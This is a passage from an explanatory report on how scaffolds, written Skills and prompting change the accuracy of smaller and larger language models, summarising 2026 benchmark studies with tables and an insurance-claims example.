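GPT-5.4-mini averaged 48.8 percent accuracy without a scaffold and 76.3 percent across 57 runs with one. Every run beat the plain model, and the best reached 91.2 percent. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 61.9 percent without a scaffold. The best run corrected 1,717 of GPT-5.4-mini's wrong answers and made 105 of its correct answers wrong, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

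The table shows GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy in percent with scaffolds from three builders, averaged over six runs each. The last row is a human-designed scaffold from *UserHarness* (Qian, Liu and Ji, 2026).

| Scaffold | BigToM | Hi-ToM | MMToM-QA | MuMA-ToM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 56.9 | 41.2 | 46.9 | 48.8 |
| Built by GPT-5.4-mini | 98.1 | 64.9 | 61.9 | 47.4 | 68.1 |
| Built by Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.0 | 79.1 | 78.8 | 87.6 | 85.6 |
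| Built by GPT-5.5 | 100.0 | 80.3 | 84.2 | 85.7 | 87.5 |
| *UserHarness* | 95.3 | 86.6 | 98.2 | 95.7 | 93.9 |

GPT-5.4-mini gained 17 to 22 points from scaffolds it built for itself, depending on the coding software it worked in. About 60 percent of that gain came from BigToM and almost none from MuMA-ToM. *Self-Harness* (2026) also had models revise their own scaffolds, and scores on held-out tasks rose in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. So scaffolds can help without a strong builder, but a strong builder made the gain much larger in these tests.

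Having the builder think more also helped. Scaffolds built by Opus 4.7 averaged 71.1 percent at the model's lowest effort setting and 85.6 percent at its highest. The number of test runs made little difference.

Results varied between repeats with the same builder. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced scaffolds that scored 66.9, 87.0 and 82.9 percent in one coding program. The widest differences came from scaffolds that relied on code to find the answers, because a single logic error can affect hundreds of questions. Qian and colleagues suggest building two or three scaffolds and keeping the one that does best on the validation questions.

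The starting score of 48.8 percent is probably too low, because GPT-5.4-mini scored no better than guessing on BigToM. Qian, Liu and Ji tested the same model on the same questions with a plain prompt that let it reason before answering, and it scored 76.4 percent. When they added the rules for tracking beliefs to the prompt, it scored 96.7 percent. Much of the BigToM gain therefore needed no code. The other three tests are better evidence for scaffolds, because GPT-5.5's scaffold raised the average score on them from 48.3 to 83.4 percent.

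### How much of the work the code did

Nearly all the scaffolds forced answers into a fixed format, set the temperature to zero and chose a prompt by testing. Only three of the 57 used self-consistency, which takes a vote among several sampled answers. Just over half included code that computed some answers itself.

Such code can be simple. For the story about the file, a program keeps a list of who is in the room. When someone moves the file, the program updates the location that everyone present believes it to be in and leaves everyone else's belief unchanged. It can then look up the answer to a question about the clerk's belief. The difficult part is turning the sentences into events, but even that is easy if every story uses the same few phrases.

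For 18 of the runs, Qian and colleagues could measure the share of questions that code or fixed rules answered without the target model. Scaffolds with a higher share tended to score higher (correlation 0.72). In one scaffold, code or rules answered every question and scored 87.9 percent, so replacing GPT-5.4-mini with a much worse model would not have changed the score.

Stronger builders wrote both more code and better code, so the correlation doesn't mean that adding code always helps. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 each built a scaffold in which code answered about three-quarters of the questions, but GPT-5.4-mini's scored 74.9 percent and GPT-5.5's scored 87.2 percent. A scaffold built by Sonnet 4.6 scored 87.0 percent with code answering less than half of the questions.

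Lou and colleagues took this approach to its limit by having Gemini 2.5 Flash write programs that play the 16 single-player games without calling any model. The programs earned an average reward of 0.870, compared with 0.745 when Flash played with a legality checker, so Flash was evidently better at writing programs to play these games than at playing them itself. GPT-5.2 at high effort averaged 0.844, but it beat the programs on five games and lost to them on three, with eight ties. Running the programs cost almost nothing, whereas the GPT-5.2 tests cost about $640.

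### A better model or a program that fits the test

A high score with a scaffold reflects the whole system. Testers can measure the model's contribution by swapping it for another model or removing it. Qian, Liu and Ji did both with their human-designed scaffold, in which the model translates the story into facts, rules derive an answer, and the model checks the reasoning. On Hi-ToM, every model they tested scored between 86 and 88 percent with the scaffold. A version with rules and no model scored 86.4 percent, so the models added almost nothing on that benchmark.

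The rules alone scored 91.3 percent on MMToM-QA and 93.7 percent on MuMA-ToM, far above GPT-5.4 with a plain prompt. On BigToM they scored 6.8 percent, so far below chance that reversing every answer would have scored 93 percent. The researchers had refined the rules using the test questions, though not the answers, so the rules may depend on regularities in the wording. The researchers warn that existing tests may overestimate how well models understand other minds.

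Qian and colleagues argue that exploiting regularities isn't cheating, because finding them is part of the builder's skill. That is reasonable if the purpose is to compare builders, or if a user's real inputs are just as regular. If the insurer's customers all fill in the same web form, a program that reads the form is cheaper and more reliable than any model.

The result is much weaker evidence that GPT-5.4-mini can now reason about beliefs in a new story. Testing on randomly held-out questions can't settle this, because BigToM's stories come from templates and the same templates would appear on both sides of the split. A stricter test would use stories from a different source or paraphrase the existing ones. Similarly, the insurer could build its scaffold on letters from some regions and test it on letters from others.

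### Giving the larger model the same scaffold

Qian and colleagues point out that many of their scaffolds lifted GPT-5.4-mini above GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.4 had no scaffold, so this is only a substitution comparison. Better prompts would also have raised GPT-5.4's score. GPT-5.4 averaged about 76 percent on the four tests in *UserHarness* when its prompt included the rules for tracking beliefs, as much as GPT-5.4-mini did with the automatically built scaffolds.

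*UserHarness* also compares GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4 under the same conditions. With plain prompts, they averaged 53.7 and 70.8 percent on the four tests. With the same scaffold, they averaged 93.9 and 94.6 percent, which cut the gap from 17.1 points to 0.6, or by 96 percent. The scaffold's rules handled most of the task for both models, so the differences between the models mattered less.

Accuracy also fell in an experiment where Qian, Liu and Ji let each model overrule the scaffold's answer when it judged the reasoning faulty. Every model tested did worse, because many of the answers they rejected were correct. The insurer should likewise keep the result of its date calculation, even if the model disagrees with it.

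### When a scaffold makes a model worse

A model that already does well has less to gain. Qian and colleagues had five builders write scaffolds for both GPT-5.4-mini and the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-5.4-mini's average accuracy rose from 48.8 to 75.0 percent and Gemini's from 76.1 to 87.1, so the gap between them fell from 27.3 points to 12.1. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after scaffolding.

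| Test | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| BigToM | 50 → 89 | 49 → 92 |
| Hi-ToM | 57 → 73 | 82 → 77 |
| MMToM-QA | 41 → 70 | 75 → 84 |
| MuMA-ToM | 47 → 71 | 98 → 96 |

Across builders, tests and targets, the gain had a correlation of 0.75 with headroom, the share of questions the target got wrong without help. Qian and colleagues call this a "headroom law" and take it as a sign that scaffolds recover abilities the model has but doesn't use reliably. But some of the correlation arises because gain and headroom are both calculated from the starting score, and a lower starting score makes both larger. The correlation would appear even if the scaffolds' code, rather than the model, answered the questions and brought every model to about the same score.

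On average, these builders' scaffolds did not lower GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy on any test. They lowered Gemini's accuracy in 9 of 20 combinations of builder and test, and every builder made it worse on at least one test. BigToM accounts for 96 percent of Gemini's overall gain. It seems unlikely that a model with 98 percent on MuMA-ToM had to guess on BigToM, so the plain prompt or the scoring may have been at fault there too. If so, the scaffolds helped Gemini very little.

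The obvious remedy is to skip the scaffold on questions the model already answers well. The builders did this to some extent, using less code for Gemini. But they had only 45 MuMA-ToM questions, so each answer changed the score by 2.2 points and they could not have detected a loss of 2 points. The insurer should therefore use several hundred old letters of each kind to decide when to use its scaffold, and then measure the result on other letters.

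### One small model in three roles

Long tasks across many programs have fewer regularities that code can exploit. In *Three Roles, One Model*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps with 457 commands. The model writes code to carry out a request, receives the result and continues.

The researchers first studied the failures. In the most common pattern, the model called a command without reading its documentation, got an error and guessed at corrections. The failed attempts filled its limited context until it lost the login details it had obtained, so it started logging in again.

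The scaffold calls the same unchanged model in three roles. A summarizer shortens the history when it grows too long but copies login details and earlier results exactly. The main agent uses this summary to write the next piece of code. A corrector then revises the code, with access to the documentation and the latest result but not the history, so that earlier confusion cannot influence it.

The share of tasks completed rose from 5.4 to 8.9 percent at full precision, and from 3.0 to 5.9 percent with a compressed version of the model. With 168 tasks, these are gains of six and five tasks. A net gain of six would be statistically significant at the 5 percent level in a paired test only if the model with the scaffold also completed every task that the plain model completed. The full-precision gain came entirely from the easiest third of the tasks.

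McClendon and colleagues note that their system beat the 7.1 percent published for DeepSeek-Coder 33B, a model four times the size, but that the difference isn't statistically significant. DeepSeek-Coder also ran without this scaffold. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 48.8 percent, so the scaffold closed only about 8 percent of the gap between Qwen and GPT-4o.

The starting score may again be too low. Another research team measured an average of 15.0 percent for Qwen3-8B on the same tasks, with four attempts at each and no added memory. McClendon and colleagues attribute the difference to the repeated attempts, but those would raise the chance of at least one success, not the average. Differences in the setup are a likelier cause, and they apparently affected the score more than the scaffold did.

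With the compressed model, failures from wrongly specified commands fell from 29 to 15, while planning failures rose from 43 to 54. GPT-4o sorted the errors, so the counts are approximate. They suggest that the scaffold got the model past some early mistakes, but that the model then failed later because its plan was bad. The corrector worked in isolation, so on the hardest tasks it sometimes made up login details that were available in the history.

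### Matching the scaffold to the model

Popular agent scaffolds are designed for capable models. In *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, Wang and Huang (2026) compared five scaffolds on 18 tasks that each required the model to produce files, using four models small enough to run on an ordinary graphics card. They built one of the scaffolds, Mingbird, for small models. Scores are out of 100, with partial credit for incomplete work and zero for runs that exceeded the time limit.

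| Model size | Mingbird | pi | goose | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 billion | 66 | 17 | 19 | 11 | 1 |
| 1.9 billion | 59 | 41 | 37 | 30 | 3 |
| 3.7 billion | 76 | 71 | 26 | 0 | 28 |
| 4.7 billion | 97 | 89 | 72 | 63 | 15 |

The choice of scaffold mattered more than a severalfold increase in parameters. The smallest model scored 66 with Mingbird, well above the 3.7-billion-parameter model's score with goose. The 66 is uncertain, since two repeats gave 50 and 43, but Mingbird still beat goose on the smallest model when the researchers reran both.

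Turning off all six checks that Mingbird runs before the agent may finish made no significant difference at any model size, although its designers had expected these checks to be its main advantage. Removing a single rule that blocks repeated actions lowered the smallest model's score by 41 points. The small models' main problem was getting stuck. In 127 of 357 runs, the agent produced none of the required files. 85 of those runs ended without any error, so judging success by exit status would have counted them as finished.

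These results don't establish that scaffolds help small models more than large ones. Wang and Huang found that whether they did depended on which scaffolds and models the comparison included. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), a comparison on general research tasks, found that scaffold effects differed by model. In one part of its data, a scaffold that significantly helped the reference model appears to have hurt Claude Haiku.

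A scaffold that suits one model can also harm another. *Reinforcement Building* (2026) tested agents on software security tasks and found that a scaffold built for Muse-Glimmer-30B lowered GPT-OSS-120B's success rate by 12.2 points. The same scaffold raised Gemma-4-31B's success rate by 24.5 points, but one built for Gemma raised it by 32.2. A user who changes models should therefore retest the scaffold, as with an optimized prompt, and consider rebuilding it.

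### What a scaffold can compute that a short answer cannot

In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) prove that a scaffold can solve problems that a model alone cannot solve in a short answer. Their example is finding out whether a route exists from one town to another, given N towns joined by one-way roads. A table describes the roads, with a 1 wherever a road leads from one town to another.

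With a scaffold, the model only has to determine whether a road leads from one town to another, by reading one entry in the table. The scaffold keeps a list of the towns it has reached. It queries the model about roads from each of these to every other town, adds any new towns to the list, and continues until it finds the destination or has no towns left to check. This takes at most N² queries for N towns, or 10,000 for 100 towns.

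Without the scaffold, the model has to decide from the whole table whether a route exists. Language models process each token through a fixed number of layers, however large the table is. Under standard assumptions, such a model can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which circuits of a fixed depth can solve. Route finding is among the hardest problems in another class, NL. Most theorists believe that NL contains problems outside TC⁰. If they are right, no such model can answer correctly for every map.

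The limit remains even if the model reasons briefly, with the number of reasoning tokens growing only with the logarithm of the input's length. Doubling the input then adds only a fixed number of tokens. A fixed-depth circuit can check all the possible chains of reasoning at once because there are few enough of them. For example, ten tokens with two choices each allow only 1,024 chains. Longer reasoning can overcome the limit because the model can write out the search step by step.

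The proof is about maps of unlimited size, so it doesn't establish the size at which a particular model starts to fail. It also doesn't show that scaffolds help with ordinary work. In the example, the scaffold's code does the searching, and the model does a lookup that code could also do. Similarly, code in the theory-of-mind scaffolds kept track of who believed what.

Gai and colleagues also tested whether a model can learn to do a scaffold's work by itself. On competition mathematics, their scaffold called Qwen3-1.7B up to 85 times per problem, first for separate solutions and then for new solutions that combined earlier ones. With the scaffold, the model reached 43.6 percent. After training on records of this process, the same model leveled off near 36 percent when answering in one pass. A 4-billion-parameter model with the same training closed the gap. *Harness-Zero* (2026) notes that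 improving a scaffold leaves the model unchanged, so the gains are lost when the scaffold is removed.

More reasoning also closed the gap between a small model working alone and one with a scaffold. In a test with arithmetic expressions of 20 operations, a small model trained to write out only the first few steps did far worse alone than with a scaffold that checked each step. Once it had learned to write out 19 or 20 steps, it did as well alone as with the scaffold. A scaffold that breaks a calculation into steps should therefore help GPT-6 Luna more with reasoning turned off than on.

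## Written procedures for agents

An agent is a language model running in a loop with software that carries out its requests. The model generates a request, such as to read a file, run a command or search a database. The software carries it out and adds the result to the prompt, and the model then chooses the next step or ends the task. Qwen3-8B worked this way in the AppWorld tests. Most of the other scaffolds described so far fix the order of the steps in code. An agent chooses its own steps and may choose badly, so developers often give it written procedures to follow.

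### How a Skill works

The most common format for such procedures is the Skill, which Anthropic introduced in October 2025. A Skill is a folder with a main instruction file that begins with a name and a short description. The folder can also hold other documents and scripts.

Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* explains how an agent reads a Skill in stages. At startup, the software puts only the names and descriptions of the installed Skills into the prompt. If the model thinks one is relevant, it reads that Skill's main instruction file. That file may point to others, which the model opens only if it needs them. For example, Anthropic's Skill for PDF documents has a separate file on filling in forms. The Skill also includes a script that lists a form's fields, which the model can run without reading the script or the PDF into its context.

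The insurer's Skill could have the description "Turns household claim letters into database records". Its main file would list the steps, a second file would define "escape of water" and the other categories, and a script would count the days between two dates. An agent drafting a letter to a customer would load only the description.

Anthropic made the format an open standard in December 2025, and other companies' agents now support it. By the spring of 2026, *SkillsBench* had counted about two million Skills, including some duplicates. Most are simple. The median instruction file is about 1,200 tokens long, and 60 percent of the downloadable folders contained only an instruction file.

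### How much expert-written Skills help

*SkillsBench* measures the benefit on 87 tasks in eight fields, including finance, cybersecurity and natural science. A specialist would need at least an hour for each of 81 of these tasks. Contributors supplied the Skills from public collections or their own professional experience, and reviewers rejected any that revealed a task's answer. The task instructions never mention the Skills, so the agent has to decide to open them. A test program marks the result as a pass or a fail.

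The researchers tested 18 combinations of model and agent software, running each task three times with Skills and three times without. Skills raised the mean pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 percent, and every combination improved. The gains were largest in natural science, at 28.8 points, and smallest in mathematics, at 9.7. The researchers suggest that training covers mathematics and programming better than specialized scientific procedures.

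In one task, agents had to use river records to identify places at risk of flooding. Without a Skill, they improvised a statistical method and passed 1.9 percent of the time. With a Skill that gave the US Geological Survey's standard method and the code to apply it, the pass rate rose to 68.5 percent.

Thirteen tasks had lower pass rates with Skills. The researchers found that some Skills led agents to use elaborate methods when a simpler one would have worked, or called for tools the agents couldn't debug.

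### Small and large models with the same Skills

The agent software affects how much a model gains from Skills. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points in Claude Code, Anthropic's own program, but only 11.1 in OpenHands, an open-source alternative. Comparisons between models should therefore use the same software. The table gives percentage pass rates in OpenHands without and with Skills.

| Cheaper and larger model | Cheaper model | Larger model | Gap in points |
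|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 | 33.5 → 47.2 | 42.1 → 53.1 | 8.6 → 5.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.5 | 29.9 → 41.4 | 51.5 → 67.3 | 21.6 → 25.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.0 → 20.1 | 33.8 → 52.8 | 17.8 → 32.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.5 → 44.7 | 26.9 → 50.1 | −0.6 → 5.4 |

When both models had Skills, the gap narrowed for the Claude pair and widened for the other three. *SkillsBench* concludes that smaller models with Skills can match larger models without them. Sonnet did, scoring 47.2 percent with Skills, compared with 42.1 for Opus without them. But Sonnet is Anthropic's middle tier, and with Skills it cost $10.15 per run, almost as much as plain Opus at $10.99. Even with Skills, GPT-5.4 Mini scored 10 points below plain GPT-5.5, and Flash Lite scored nearly 14 below plain Gemini 3.1 Pro.

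Each of these pass rates has a margin of error of about 5 or 6 points, even if all 261 runs behind it are independent. Sonnet's lead over plain Opus could therefore be due to chance, as could the changes in the Claude and GPT gaps. The 15-point increase in the Gemini gap is harder to attribute to chance.

Flash Lite gained only 4.1 points, the least of any model. It opened a relevant Skill in 46 percent of runs, but that can't be the main reason for its small gain, because Gemini 3.1 Pro opened one in 54 percent and gained 19 points. Flash Lite seems to have had trouble carrying out the procedures. The four models that gained most in OpenHands started with middling scores, between 26.9 and 33.4 percent. They may have been strong enough to follow a procedure but not to work it out themselves.

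A smaller experiment on some of the same tasks also found a larger benefit for the stronger model. In *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* (2026), Skills added 27 to 36 points for GPT-5.5 and 18 to 26 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, depending on how the researchers presented them.

### Why another study found larger gains for small models

Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues at Tessl, a company that runs a public registry of Skills, reported the opposite pattern in *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (June 2026). They collected about 500 published Skills, had AI agents create about 1,000 tasks from them, and ran 19 models on each task with and without the Skill. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then gave every result two scores out of 100, one for whether the agent produced what the user asked for (goal completion) and one for whether it worked in the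 way the Skill prescribes (instruction following). The overall score is the average of the two.

| Model | Overall | Instruction following | Goal completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.4 → 84.1 | 43.6 → 75.3 | 85.3 → 93.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.6 → 92.7 | 59.8 → 88.0 | 93.3 → 97.5 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 63.0 → 81.9 | 40.8 → 70.4 | 85.3 → 93.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.2 → 88.2 | 56.5 → 79.9 | 92.0 → 96.5 |
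| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58.3 → 71.4 | 37.3 → 58.1 | 79.3 → 84.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.4 → 88.5 | 51.9 → 81.5 | 89.0 → 95.6 |

Haiku gained more than Opus in overall score, and GPT-5.4 nano gained more than GPT-5.4. Flash Lite is again an exception, and two of Nvidia's Nemotron models gained only 5.5 and 8.2 points.

The scoring favors agents that have the Skill, because the instruction-following criteria come from the Skill. In one task, the agent had to repair a script that used an outdated command-line program from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agent earned 10 points for removing every mention of the old program and 10 for checking the user's identity with one exact command from the Skill. An agent without the Skill could get those points only if it already knew the new commands. Shaposhnikov and colleagues acknowledge that their design makes an improvement likely.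 They also told the agent that the relevant Skill was installed, which users don't always do.

Skills narrowed two of the gaps in the table on goal completion, the more neutral measure. GPT-5.4 nano went from 6.7 points behind GPT-5.4 to 3.1, and Haiku went from 8.0 points behind Opus to 4.5. Haiku with a Skill scored about the same as plain Opus. But the small models' normalized gains were no higher than the large models', at 55 percent for nano compared with 56 for GPT-5.4, and 52 percent for Haiku compared with 63 for Opus. As in the grammar study, the gaps shrank mainly because the large models had little headroom. Flash Lite's normalized gain was only 26 percent, compared with 60 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the gap between them grew slightly.

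Task difficulty probably explains much of the disagreement between the two studies. Haiku completed most of the Tessl tasks without help, so it mainly needed instructions on the preferred way of doing them. The *SkillsBench* tasks take specialists hours, and a small model can have the procedure and still fail to carry it out. The insurer's task is closer in difficulty to the Tessl tasks, so a Skill is more likely to bring a small model's performance close to a large one's.

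### Skills that agents write for themselves

Experts are expensive, so it would be convenient if agents could write their own Skills. *SkillsBench* tested this with three strong combinations of model and software. In one session, the agent read the task and wrote Skills for it, but was told not to solve the task. In a second session, the agent attempted the task with only those Skills.

The agents' pass rates were lower than with no Skills, by 8.1 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.3 for GPT-5.5 and 11.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Expert-written Skills had raised the same three pass rates by 18 to 25 points.

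To find out why, the researchers read the records of a few runs with especially striking results. In 10 of 12 runs by GPT-5.5 and Gemini, the agent never opened the Skills it had been given. With Opus, both sessions shared one run, and writing the Skill sometimes left no time for the task. In one case the agent created a correct 3D file while preparing its Skill, left it in a temporary folder because it had been told not to solve the task, and never submitted it.

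Some self-written Skills also contained mistakes stated confidently. One included an instruction to treat the measurements in a 3D scan as millimeters, and both agents that used it reported a mass wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The expert's Skill included a warning against that assumption. However, the researchers later changed the test to accept millimeters as well, which weakens the example.

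These findings don't fully explain the drop. A Skill that the agent never opens should leave the agent's score unchanged, so unused Skills can't account for a loss of 11 points. A few missing runs seem to have been counted as failures, but they could explain at most about 3 points for Gemini and 1 for the others.

Agents usually do better with Skills written from experience. In *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had each of six models attempt a set of practice tasks. A writer model then condensed the records of those attempts, both successful and failed, into a Skill for new tasks of the same kind. The Skill helped in 75 percent of the 150 combinations of writer, agent and task type, and hurt in the rest. Skills based only on failed attempts did worst, perhaps because they covered what to avoid but not what works.

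The gains were small and didn't depend on model size in any consistent way. On average across the five types of task, GPT-5.4 gained more than GPT-5.4 mini (4.8 points against 2.6), but Gemini 3.1 Pro gained less than Flash-Lite (1.2 against 3.0). The best model at a task also wasn't always the best at writing a Skill for it. On spreadsheet work, GPT-5.4 performed best but wrote the least helpful Skills, while Flash-Lite wrote the most helpful ones.

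### Writing a useful Skill

A useful Skill tells the agent what to do in a specific situation, especially one it would otherwise get wrong. For the insurer, "If the letter gives no date for the damage, write 'unknown'; do not use the date of the letter" would help more than "Check all dates carefully".

Huang and colleagues found that Skills that worked were more likely to explain how particular failures happen, give specific actions, and list risky actions to avoid. Telling the writer model to include these three features improved the resulting Skills in all nine combinations tested, by an average of 1.55 points. Asking instead for general qualities such as clarity, completeness and good structure lowered scores by 0.59 points. Whether a Skill used lists or ordinary paragraphs made no significant difference.

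A good Skill is hard to recognize by reading it. When Huang and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 two Skills and asked which would work better, it chose correctly 46 percent of the time, no better than guessing. When the Skills' actual performance differed by at least 5 points, it was right only 16 percent of the time. Giving it the three features as criteria raised its overall accuracy to 74 percent, but that figure may be too high because the researchers had derived the criteria from the same kind of comparison, apparently using some of the same pairs. The insurer should test a Skill on old letters before relying on it.

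Short Skills seem to work better than long ones. In *SkillsBench*, tasks with up to three Skills gained 18 to 19 points, and those with four or more gained 10. The half of the tasks with the shortest documentation gained about 20 points, while the five tasks with the longest gained 0.7. But these comparisons are between different tasks, and the ones that need long instructions may be harder to help with. *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* varied the presentation on the same tasks and found only small, uncertain effects.

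The best amount of detail also depends on the model. Anthropic warns that instructions that work for Opus may need more detail for Haiku. But *Skill is Not One-Size-Fits-All* (2026) found the reverse within Google's Gemma 3 family. On simulated household tasks, the models with 4 and 12 billion parameters did best with concise Skills, and the one with 27 billion did best with detailed ones. Size alone is a poor guide, because Qwen3-4B did best with medium-length Skills even though it is about as large as the smallest Gemma.

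Based on the tasks with the largest gains, *SkillsBench* recommends including a working script with sensible defaults, naming the right data source and its quirks, and stating the exact file format required for the result. It also suggests saying when the procedure does not apply, offering a simpler fallback, and making the short description specific enough for the agent to match the procedure to a task.

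### Finding the right Skill in a library

Most of the results so far come from agents that had the right Skills available. In ordinary use, an agent may have to choose from hundreds of Skills, and there may be none that fits the task. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, measured how this affects pass rates. They collected 34,198 published Skills and ran three models on 84 *SkillsBench* tasks under increasingly realistic conditions. The table gives pass rates in percent.

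| Condition | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Skills | 35.4 | 21.8 | 20.5 |
| Hand-picked Skills, with an instruction to open them all | 55.4 | 38.5 | 41.2 |
| Hand-picked Skills, agent decides which to open | 51.2 | 38.9 | 31.6 |
| Agent searches a library that includes the hand-picked Skills | 40.1 | 33.5 | 26.7 |
| Agent searches a library without them | 38.4 | 19.8 | 19.7 |

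When the models had to search the library, Opus lost 70 percent of its gain from hand-picked Skills, Qwen lost 44 percent and Kimi lost 32 percent. Once the researchers removed the hand-picked Skills from the library, little or no benefit remained. Kimi and Qwen scored 2.0 and 0.8 points lower than they had without Skills. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that irrelevant material misleads weaker models more easily, but the drops are well within the range of chance. None of the three is a small model, so it remains unclear how a model like Haiku would cope with a large library.

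Agents lose some of the benefit because they don't open Skills that would help. With the hand-picked Skills directly available, Opus opened all of them in only 49 percent of runs, and in only 31 percent when irrelevant Skills appeared alongside them. Agents lose more when they have to search for Skills, because the best search method put only about two-thirds of the hand-picked Skills among its first five results.

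Other studies report similar difficulties. In *Comparative Approaches to Agent Retrieval over Large Skill Libraries*, Kolluru and Sportsman (2026) searched a library of 690 Skills, and the right one appeared in the top five results for 73.5 percent of requests. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which the share of correct choices was at least 96 percent with up to 32 Skills, 78 percent with 128, and 64 percent with 256. In *SkillNet* (2026), agents with a library of more than 2,000 Skills did worse than agents with the correct ones, especially on hard tasks.

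Hand-picked Skills may also fit their tasks unusually well. Liu and colleagues argue that those in *SkillsBench* can come close to a complete solution. For a task about counting flood days, one Skill explains how to download water levels, another gives the address of the flood thresholds, and a third contains code for counting the days. *SkillsBench* rejected Skills that contained answers, but it acknowledges that its Skills are better than average, scoring a mean of 10.1 on its own 12-point quality scale, compared with 6.2 for published Skills in general.

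An agent can recover some of the loss by adapting the Skills it finds. Liu and colleagues had the agent attempt the task once, then combine the useful parts of several Skills into a new one and start again. With the hand-picked Skills in the library, this raised Opus's score from 40.1 to 48.2 percent but lowered Kimi's from 33.5 to 26.7. The extra attempt at each task also reduces the saving from using a cheap model.

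*SkillBuffBench* aims to directly measure what agents lose by having to search for a Skill, by comparing agents that have no Skills, hand-picked Skills or an installed library. It also varies whether the agent remembers earlier successes, which might give it the same knowledge as a Skill. Its November 2026 paper describes four research tasks in materials science and biology but has no results, because the evaluation was still in progress. The 11 models it lists include Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra but not Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna, so its eventual results may be of little use for judging the cheapest models.

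The insurer can avoid most of this problem because every incoming letter needs the same procedure. Its software can put the claims Skill into every prompt, so the model doesn't have to find it. If the insurer later adds Skills for other kinds of mail, code can choose among them based on which address or web form received the message.

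## What prompting cannot supply

A Skill can give the insurer's model instructions for handling a letter, but the model still needs any facts the Skill omits, and it has to follow every rule and get every step right. When it lacks a fact or can't follow the instructions reliably, rewording the prompt rarely helps, and the remedy depends on the cause.

| Cause | What the user sees | Quick test | What may help |
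|---|---|---|---|
| The model never learned a fact | A confident wrong name or code, or a refusal | Paste the fact into the prompt and ask again | Retrieval, a glossary, a larger model |
| The model learned the fact but can't recall it | Right answers to some wordings and not others | Offer the answer among several choices | Reasoning, different wording |
| Errors accumulate over a long task | Every step works alone, but the whole job fails | Start the model halfway, with correct earlier results | Checks between steps, shorter tasks |
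| The prompt has too many rules | The model breaks a different rule each time | Remove half the rules | Several smaller prompts, checks in code |
| The model runs out of tokens | An empty reply or one that stops midway | Double the token limit | A higher limit, less reasoning |

### Facts the model never learned

Small models store far fewer facts than large ones. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) is a set of 1,000 short questions about obscure facts. The table shows six models' percentage scores without search or other tools.

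| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50.9 | 43.7 | 5.4 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 17.3 | 23.1 | 59.6 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 10.2 | 32.0 | 57.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3 | 43.6 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.8 | 69.1 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 10.2 | 73.8 | 16.0 |

Nano and Flash Lite got the same number right, but Flash Lite gave more than twice as many wrong answers because Nano more often declined to answer. All the scores are low partly because the benchmark's creators removed questions that every leading model got right. Small open-weight models do no better. On the original SimpleQA questions, *KoSimpleQA* (2025) reports 1.9 percent for Gemma 3 1B and 9.5 percent for Gemma 3 27B.

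Newer small models reason better than older ones but don't seem to know much more. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested models on about 1,300 factual questions of increasing obscurity. Across 93 open-weight models, accuracy rose by about 16 points for every tenfold increase in parameters, so a model with 8 billion parameters would trail one with 800 billion by about 32 points. Among models of the same size released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy rose by a statistically insignificant 1.6 points a year. Li calculates that it would have risen by about 15 points a year if knowledge per parameter had grown as fast as other abilities. For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted knowledge better than the parameters used for each token.

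Small models have the most trouble with rare facts. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, had 38 models list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, then checked them against library databases. They could fully verify 72 percent of the references from a 405-billion-parameter Llama model, but only 30 percent of those from an 8-billion-parameter one. They fitted this formula to the results:

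quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which keeps the score between 0 and 1. For climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, the formula gives a score of 0.26 for a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.81 for one with 405 billion. For preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32 works, the scores are 0.04 and 0.35. The formula explains about 60 percent of the variation, so it's only a rough guide to any particular model.

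The smallest models filled in a template instead of recalling real works. Eight of the nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B were the same 1971 book with different dates. Qwen3 8B listed a first author named Smith on all 24 topics. An insurer that sees the same plausible policy number or surname in unrelated records should suspect that the model is filling in a template there too.

### How much a model can store

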